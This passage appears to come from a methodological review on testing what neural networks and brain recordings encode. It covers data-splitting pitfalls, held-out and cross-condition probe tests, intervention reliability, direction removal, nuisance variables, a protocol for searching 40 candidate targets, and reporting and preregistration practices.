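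*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same three datasets and found that much of this depended on how the original study had split the data. That study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar for reasons that have nothing to do with language, and a model can use that similarity to predict the test data.

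Hadidi and colleagues built a feature space that contains no information about language. It has one column for each moment of the recording, blurred across neighbouring moments of the same passage, sentence or story. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets. When they kept each passage, sentence or story entirely within either the training or the test data, its score fell to zero because nothing learned from it applied to a new one. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but remained well above zero.

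They then asked how much of GPT2-XL's success a simpler feature space M could account for, using

Ω = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of M) / R² of GPT2-XL

If A is GPT2-XL and B is M in the first example of variance partitioning above, this is 1 − 0.10/0.30, or 67 per cent. The last column of the table covers whole passages, sentences or stories. Its simple features are position in the text and the number of words per recording. For passages, they also include a fixed list of numbers for each word.

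| Dataset | People | Explained by closeness in time, random splits | Explained by simple features, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, brain scans | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Sentences, electrodes | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories, brain scans | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Changing the split lowered some scores more than others and changed which layers predicted best. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted best with random splits, while the middle layers predicted best with splits that kept passages whole. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues summarised the activations. With whole texts, the link with next-word prediction was also no longer significant unless the comparison included simple models that give each word the same numbers in every context.

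Position and word rate also explained more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that untrained models might succeed because the transformer design is itself somewhat brain-like. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler mechanism. One of the network's operations turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average. If researchers add up the activations of all the words in a sentence, the total grows with every word, so it can be used to estimate the sentence's length even when all the weights are random.

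Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other brain data, only one had split its data at random. Studies with longer and more natural stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. Part of what position explains may also be real language processing, since activity at many electrodes in the sentence data increases from word to word as the meaning builds up. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that similarities between models and brain scans persist under other measures and occur only for models trained on human language, which a shared position signal alone would not obviously explain.

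Even with a sound split, the best-predicting candidate may not be the right one. Avitan and Golan tested this in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), using 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. They used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, then fitted all 20 models to them. The model that had generated the judgements did not always fit them best. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same idea to the spring by simulating activations from one candidate and scoring the other candidates on them.

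Additional measurements can separate candidates with equal scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compares vision models by their pattern of similarity to many brain regions, rather than to one region at a time. Models that were nearly equal in their similarity to a single region differed sharply in their patterns across regions.

### Applying this to artificial networks

A researcher can fit an encoding model to a network's activations in the same way as to a voxel, as the reverse probes for the spring did. For a target search, this has an advantage that a linear probe lacks. Suppose one activation in Othello-GPT records whether the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move, as +1 or −1. As in the earlier calculation, separate columns for colour and turn predict nothing. But if the researcher gives each of the four combinations of colour and turn its own column, the encoding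 model fits perfectly, with these predictions:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | +1 | −1 |
| White disc | −1 | +1 |

The pattern shows that the activation encodes ownership, although ownership was not on the list. The method works only when the columns are detailed enough to express the right variable and few enough to inspect. One column per possible board could also express ownership, but most test boards would not have appeared in training, so the model could predict nothing for them.

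The problem with random splits also applies to language models. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a language model's activations are at two positions in a text, and found that the similarity fades more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Training and testing a probe on random positions from the same documents could therefore inflate its scores most in the deep layers and change which layer looks best. Splitting and shuffling by whole episodes or documents, as described earlier, guards against this and against the slow drift that misled the search for action values.

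Noise is different. If a researcher runs a network twice on the same input, the activations are normally identical, so the usual noise ceiling is 1. A low R² then means that the features leave something out. That something may have nothing to do with the state under study, though, and a modified ceiling can measure how much of the variance the state could explain at all. In place of repeated images, it uses different inputs that lead to the same state z, such as Othello games that reach the same position by different moves:

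ceiling = variance of the average activation for each z / total variance of the activation

No feature space built from z can exceed this ceiling. If ownership explains 45 per cent of an activation's variance and the ceiling is 50 per cent, little about the position remains to be explained. With few games per position, the averages are unreliable and make the ceiling look too high. The contrived target from the triviality objection reaches the ceiling by definition, so a score near the ceiling doesn't prove that the features are natural.

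Experiments also take far less time and effort with a network than with a brain. Lescroart and colleagues needed new photographs and many more hours of scanning to separate distance from object categories. Someone studying an agent in a grid world can generate thousands of episodes in which two candidate features vary independently, then compare what each feature predicts that the other doesn't.

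Researchers can also change the network itself. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends treating language models as organisms that scientists can perturb. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain scans less well while keeping their ability to predict words, then compared them on other language tasks with models whose match to the brain they had preserved. They treat the two kinds of model as comparable if their word prediction doesn't differ significantly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's second warning applies here, because a difference that isn't significant may still exist and could account for part of any gap on the other tasks.

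## What each check can catch, and how to run a search

Researchers have differed widely in how freely they could choose a target and in how they tested the one they chose. The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists which of three errors the tests could have exposed: selecting a target on noise, choosing one that would succeed on almost any network, and mistaking a correlated variable for the one the network encodes.

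| Case | Targets open to choice | Who fixed them, and when | Tests of the winner | Errors the tests could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello (Nanda and colleagues) | A few labellings of the board | Researchers, after colour had failed | New games, added directions, a related label | Noise, colour as a stand-in |
| Spring (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 3 intermediates | Researchers, from textbooks, before probing | Replaced activations, simulated activations | Stand-ins among the three |
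| Force or ellipse (Liu and colleagues) | About two dozen quantities, 7 in the main comparison | Researchers, from known physics | The same probes on networks with other context lengths | Targets easy for any network |
| Dark matter (Cranmer and colleagues) | Unlimited formulas | A program, during the search | The densest clumps, held out | Noise, stand-ins that fail in dense regions |
| Equality task (Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues) | 3 algorithms, plus a learned map | Researchers chose the algorithms in advance, and training fitted the map | Held-out swaps, untrained networks | Noise, maps that fit any network |
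| Digits in another base (Darade and Thorat) | 4 steps of a formula | Researchers, from the formula, before probing | Untrained networks, activations from donor problems | Targets easy for any network, quotients as a stand-in for the digit position |
| Scene areas of the brain (Lescroart and colleagues) | 3 feature spaces | Earlier studies, before fitting | New photographs, shuffled features, shared variance | Noise, and the presence of stand-ins but not which one is right |

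None of these cases deals fully with all three errors. The lists people wrote by hand were so short that choosing a variable by luck was a minor worry, and most of the gaps involve the other two errors. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues report no results from untrained networks for the spring, and the comparison with an untrained network for Othello's ownership labels was flawed.

When a variable was chosen matters less than whether the evidence for it comes from data and tests that played no part in the choice. Nanda settled on ownership after colour had failed, yet ownership has better support than the spring intermediates, which came straight from textbooks.

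### Held-out tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest held-out test uses new examples of the same situations. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) illustrates this with a linear decoder that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs using recordings of neural activity. The decoder should work on new recordings of responses to the same pictures, even if the recordings come from the retina, which does not represent cats as a category. To test whether the decoder has found something that cats have in common, we need recordings of responses to pictures of other cats and dogs.

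New episodes are a stronger test because the probe can't benefit from near-copies of its training examples. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) split 16 exam subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight, a division that a language model has no obvious reason to encode. They then trained a probe on OLMo 3 7B to classify questions by group. When every subject appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe scored 0.802 (p = 0.0001), where guessing gives about 0.5. When they kept whole subjects out of training, it scored 0.574 (p = 0.228). The probe had apparently learned to identify each subject and map it to its group.

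Testing on new conditions goes further by using a different kind of situation from the one in the training data. Neuroscientists call the resulting score cross-condition generalization performance. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), a decoder learns to distinguish high-value from low-value options that appear on the left. The ordinary test uses held-out trials with options on the left, and the cross-condition test uses options on the right. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) does something similar with artificial networks, fitting a decoder on three quadrants of a two-dimensional space and testing it on the fourth.

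A formula in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) relates success on a new condition to the geometry of the activations. Suppose a probe learns to separate two shapes when they are red, and the researcher applies it to blue ones after re-centring the activations. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−αd / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, d is the distance between the average activations for the two blue shapes, and σ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction. α measures how closely the direction from one shape to the other matches between the two colours, and is 1 if the directions are parallel. If d is four times σ, the error is 2 per cent when α is 1, 16 per cent when α is 0.5, and 50 per cent when α is 0.

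If a probe fails on a new condition, the network may not encode the target there, or it may encode it along another direction. Fitting a new probe on that condition helps to tell these apart. If the new probe succeeds, the information is present in a different form.

The choice of condition also affects how demanding the test is. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) studied networks that predict two-dimensional fluid flow, and held out flows with Reynolds numbers (a measure of a fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity) between 286 and 389. This band lies inside the training range, so testing on it is less demanding than testing on flows beyond that range. A condition can expose a stand-in only if it breaks the correlation between the stand-in and the variable the network uses.

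### Testing the target on new networks

A target that succeeds on a newly trained network doesn't depend on a quirk of the original one. The researcher has to keep the target's definition but fit new probe weights, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can encode the same information along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of learned features, did worse than a constant guess when McCann moved it from one copy to another. After a single rotation of the activations, it did almost as well as on the original copy.

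Retraining from different random weights may be too small a change to test whether a finding generalizes. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) noticed that in four-layer networks combining two kinds of layer, the type of the top layer seemed to determine how well a probe could read the second-highest layer. The pattern held in networks trained from four new random starts. Accuracy averaged 0.9995 for one type and 0.6467 for the other, with no overlap between them. The pattern didn't hold in six-layer networks.

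Testing a probe on new networks can't reveal that its target is predictable from any network, because such a target passes every time. Detecting this requires control networks on which the probe should fail. Modgil used an untrained network and one trained on flows that followed an artificial rule instead of the laws of fluid motion. Probes predicted three properties of real flows, including the overall amount of swirling, significantly better from this second control than from the network trained on real physics. Without the second control, readers might have attributed the real-physics network's scores on those properties to knowledge of physics.

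### A worked example of a held-out parameterization

In the most demanding test, researchers leave one target out of the search, use the winning candidate to predict the probe result for that target, and only then run the probe. This test is a proposal rather than an established method, though it has precedents. Nanda and colleagues came close to it when they used a separate label for discs that had just been flipped.

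Suppose a researcher leaves compass heading, θ, out of the search, and the best-scoring candidate is heading relative to the goal, δ = θ − φ, where φ is the direction of the goal. The network might encode only δ, or both δ and θ.

By the identity given earlier, cos θ is a weighted sum of cos δ and sin δ as long as the goal's direction stays fixed. A probe for cos θ should therefore succeed on episodes with the goal in one direction, even if the network encodes only δ. But its weights should be wrong for other goal directions. If the researcher fits it on episodes with the goal to the north, where φ is 0, it learns to output cos δ. When the goal is elsewhere, that output is cos(θ − φ) instead of cos θ. With all headings equally common, its score is then

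R² = 2 cos φ − 1

If the network encodes both headings equally strongly, a probe with a very small penalty on large weights splits its weight equally between them and scores (1 + cos φ) / 2.

| Goal direction in the test episodes | R² if the network encodes only relative heading | R² if it encodes both equally strongly |
|---|---|---|
| North (0°) | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.75 |
| East (90°) | −1 | 0.5 |
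| South (180°) | −3 | 0 |

An R² of −3 means the probe gives exactly the opposite of the right answer. Nanda's odd-move and even-move probes for Othello were reversed in the same way.

The search doesn't guarantee this result, because relative heading could win whether or not the network also encodes compass heading. By contrast, success on a target such as 2 cos δ + 3 sin δ wouldn't test anything, because it would follow arithmetically from relative heading's win. Real agents also face their goals more often than they would by chance, so the researcher should recalculate the predicted values from the recorded headings and goal directions before looking at any new activations.

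If R² stays near 1 for every goal direction, the network also encodes compass heading. Relative heading would still be decodable, but we could no longer treat it as the only heading the network encodes.

Predictions for a derived target can fail. Jiang trained networks to predict which of two broad groups a bracket belonged to, and predicted that probes would identify the four finer bracket types no more than 30 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. The probes were right 59 per cent of the time in a transformer and 51 per cent in Mamba, another kind of sequence model.

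### When an intervention is an independent test

An intervention tests the winner independently if the researcher fixes the direction, the layer, the size of the change and the predicted effect before seeing how the network's output responds. In the main Othello experiment, the directions came from probes trained to read the board, not to change the moves. Nanda's first attempts were less independent because he sometimes adjusted the size of the change or switched layers until the intervention worked.

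DAS reuses the search almost completely, even when the test swaps are new, since it trains the rotation on the outcomes of swaps.

An intervention may also change more than its intended variable. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). BERT had to predict the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", and the intervention was supposed to make "boy" plural in the activations without affecting "keys". They used 40 per cent of the sentences to train the probes that guided the interventions, another 40 per cent to train separate validation probes, and the rest for testing. They also selected the validation probes' training sentences so that whether one noun was singular or plural gave no information about the other. Otherwise, a validation probe for one noun might have relied partly on the other.

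The validation probes give two scores. Completeness, C, measures how fully the intended variable changed, and selectivity, S, how little the others did. (This isn't the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.) Canby and colleagues combine them into

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability. No method was reliable in every layer, and methods that set a variable to a new value did better than those that tried to erase it. Validation probes can't show that the researcher chose the wrong target, because they use the same definition of it.

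A readable direction may also have no effect. In exploratory work, Modgil found a direction that predicted almost perfectly how a flow's energy was divided between large and small swirls. Pushing the activations along that direction did not change the flow the network produced.

### Removing one direction doesn't remove the variable

Many researchers remove the direction that a probe has found and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. Jiang found that removing the direction leaves the variable in place. The experiments used small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining rearrangements of three objects, and counting open brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its score was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

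Jiang explains this with activations that contain a variable y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses only the first copy, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. The removal makes a network that uses the first copy fail even though y is still available, but it doesn't affect a network that uses the second copy, even though that network depends on y. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needs y.

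To remove y more thoroughly, Jiang removed one direction, fitted a new probe, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On parity and rearrangements, removing a single direction had cost at most 4.9 per cent of the accuracy above chance. Repeated removal cost between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing equally many random directions cost at most 3.9 per cent. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19 and 32 per cent for two of the parity networks, which doesn't match the 4.9 per cent, but these are still smaller than the losses from repeated removal.)

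The comparison with random directions is essential because, on the bracket task, removing 100 random directions was enough to lower performance by up to 64 per cent. With 32 directions, the difference was clear in the transformer, whose performance fell by 83 per cent when the probes' directions were removed and by 4 per cent when random ones were.

Repeated removal has limits too. In most of the networks, probes could still beat chance after 100 removals. In one parity run, the probes fell to chance after 23 removals but the network lost no accuracy, so it must still have had the information in another form or place. Removing so many directions can also remove correlated variables, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show which of two related targets the network depends on.

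Jiang also found that ties between layers can distort results. In a Mamba network trained on brackets, probes were perfect at several layers, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. In two runs it was layer 2, where removing one direction reduced performance by 12 to 14 per cent. In two others it was layer 3, where removing one direction did not reduce performance. Jiang solves this by using the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best.

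### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), Klein examines nuisance variables, which are distinct from the target but may correlate with it. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service, and let N be the same for the food. The score T + 0.5N is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every review that criticises it. The score therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even though it also depends on the food.

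Klein trained 70 standard probes for each of four target-nuisance pairs, using activations from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The target and the nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of the training examples. Klein then used edits meant to change only the nuisance, such as rewriting what a review says about the food, and measured how far the probe's score moved. A sensitivity of 1 means the score moved as far as the average gap between the two target classes.

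The table gives the results for Qwen. Its second column covers probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

| Target / nuisance | Sensitivity of equally accurate probes | Probe chosen for accuracy | Probe chosen on conflicting cases | Same choice, with nuisance-erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
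| Negative review / first-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative review / negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Choosing on conflicting cases means choosing the probe with the highest AUC on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. This lowered sensitivity in three of the four settings and reduced the ordinary AUC by at most 0.012 on average. The last column adds probes from which Klein first removed the directions associated with the nuisance.

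The training data were a major cause. When the target and the nuisance agreed only half the time in training, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except service and food, where it still reached 0.28 for some Qwen probes. Edits are imperfect, though, because some may change more than the nuisance even after screening. Two language models screened these edits and accepted only 41 per cent of the food ones.

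A target search can use the same check by scoring each candidate on the cases where it disagrees with its most likely stand-in. The candidate also has to do well on ordinary cases, because a probe that outputs the opposite of the stand-in would get a perfect score on the disagreements.

In language models, a probe could always be detecting the wording of the prompt instead of the intended variable. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also trained probes to separate subjects that mainly test knowledge from subjects that mainly test reasoning. The probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in five models. But in a matched comparison, a classifier that saw only the prompt's text scored 0.755. The activations added between 0.017 and 0.070 to that score, and none of these gains was significant.

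### A protocol for 40 targets

Suppose a researcher has 40 yes/no targets for an agent in a grid world, each true half the time. The confirmation set has 250 independent episodes, and the researcher takes one random step from each. The accuracy of a probe that guesses then has a standard deviation of 3.16 percentage points.

| Plan | Tolerated error rate per test | Points above chance needed | Correct cases needed |
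|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 40 on the confirmation set, with Bonferroni | 0.125% | 3.02 × 3.16 = 9.6 | 150 of 250 |
| Test only the winner of a separate search | 5% | 1.645 × 3.16 = 5.2 | 139 of 250 |

If the right target has a true accuracy of 58 per cent, it will pass the stricter test about 28 per cent of the time and the easier one about 80 per cent. Searching 12 layers as well would bring the number of tests to 480 and raise the stricter threshold to 11.7 points, while the easier threshold would stay at 5.2.

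This comparison makes the separate search look better than it is, because the search needs its own episodes and may pick the wrong target. With 250 search episodes and 39 useless targets with independent scores, the right target ranks first about 64 per cent of the time. The whole plan therefore succeeds in 0.64 × 0.80, or about 51 per cent of cases. If the researcher instead used all 500 episodes to test all 40 targets with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would be 6.8 points, and the right target would pass about 69 per cent of the time.

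Pooling is therefore better when the researcher really has fixed the list and every other choice in advance. A separate confirmation set is better in the more common situation where definitions change during the search. Such a search could run as follows:

1. Write down the 40 definitions, the layers, the type of probe, the score and a rule for ties. For each target, name its most likely stand-ins.
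2. Generate episodes in which those stand-ins vary independently of the targets. Use, say, 500 to fit the probes, 250 to choose a winner and 250 to confirm it. Keep at least one condition and one natural target out of the search.
3. Run the search, then repeat all of it with scrambled targets and on untrained networks.
4. Freeze the winner and the runner-up, including their layers and probe weights. Write down what each remaining test should show.
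5. Open the confirmation set once, and check whether the winner is right in at least 139 cases.
6. Compare the winner with the runner-up on the confirmation cases where exactly one of the two probes is right. If there are 40 such cases, the winner has to be right in at least 26.
7. Use fresh episodes to test the held-out condition, the held-out target and an intervention. Then train a new network, refit the probe and test the same target again.

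Passing step 5 rules out luck but little else. Step 3 checks for targets that would succeed on almost any network, and steps 6 and 7 check for stand-ins. If the researcher claims success only when the winner passes every test, the tests need no further correction, because each extra requirement makes a false success less likely. If passing any one test is enough, the researcher has to correct for the number of tests.

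### What to report

Readers can judge a winning score only if they know what it competed against. A report on a target search should therefore include:

- every target tried, with its score, and the number of layers and probe settings;
- when each definition joined the list, and why;
- the number of independent episodes, how the researcher split them, and how often anyone looked at the confirmation data;
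- the best scores from the same search on scrambled targets and untrained networks;
- the runner-up's score on the confirmation data;
- the likely stand-ins, and the winner's score where they disagree with it;
- for each intervention, the data that determined its direction, layer and strength, and the score of a probe refitted afterwards;
- every prediction and its outcome, including failures and predictions that nobody could test.

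It also helps to label each result by when the researcher decided on the analysis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) calls an analysis exploratory if it had no preset decision rule, and post hoc if its claim came after the result. The paper also lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome.

Preregistration means recording the predictions and decision rules before seeing the data that will test them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted it, among other reforms, after a wave of false positives. In two of Modgil's three studies, software helped enforce preregistration by opening the test data only if the registered plan was in place and unchanged. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) extends the idea to networks, setting aside three random seeds before training and leaving the resulting networks unexamined for a later replication.

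Registering such a rule makes it harder to mistake a near miss for a success. Modgil wanted to find, without using labels, a direction that controlled the balance between large and small swirls. The rule required success in four of five newly trained networks, but the method succeeded in only three. Jiang predicted how three new kinds of task would behave. None of the predictions held in both network types, and Jiang dropped the classification behind them.

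### The cost of fixing the list too early

A list written before anyone has looked inside the network contains only what people already expect, which in Othello would have meant missing ownership.

Decision rules can also turn out to be useless. One of Modgil's criteria required the trained network to pass a threshold that the untrained network missed, which was impossible for energy because the untrained network was already far above it. McCann set four thresholds in advance and later acknowledged that three of them were bound to be met in tests within a single network. One of Jiang's planned statistics had the same value in all six versions of an experiment, so the correlation it was meant for was undefined.

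Trying out the whole procedure on exploratory data prevents most of these problems. The researcher can inspect neurons, plot errors and invent targets without looking at the confirmation data, and then register only the confirmation. Later changes are acceptable if they are dated and made before the results they affect. After the first stage of one study, Modgil doubled the smallest effect that would count and committed the change before using it to score anything.

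If the winner fails, the researcher can return to exploration and generate a new confirmation set, but this raises the overall risk of a false success above 5 per cent. If every target is useless, the risk reaches 40 per cent after ten rounds. One remedy is to tolerate a 2.5 per cent error rate in the first round and halve it in each later round, which keeps the total from exceeding 5 per cent however many rounds there are. With 250 cases, the third winner would then have to score 7.9 points above chance instead of 5.2.
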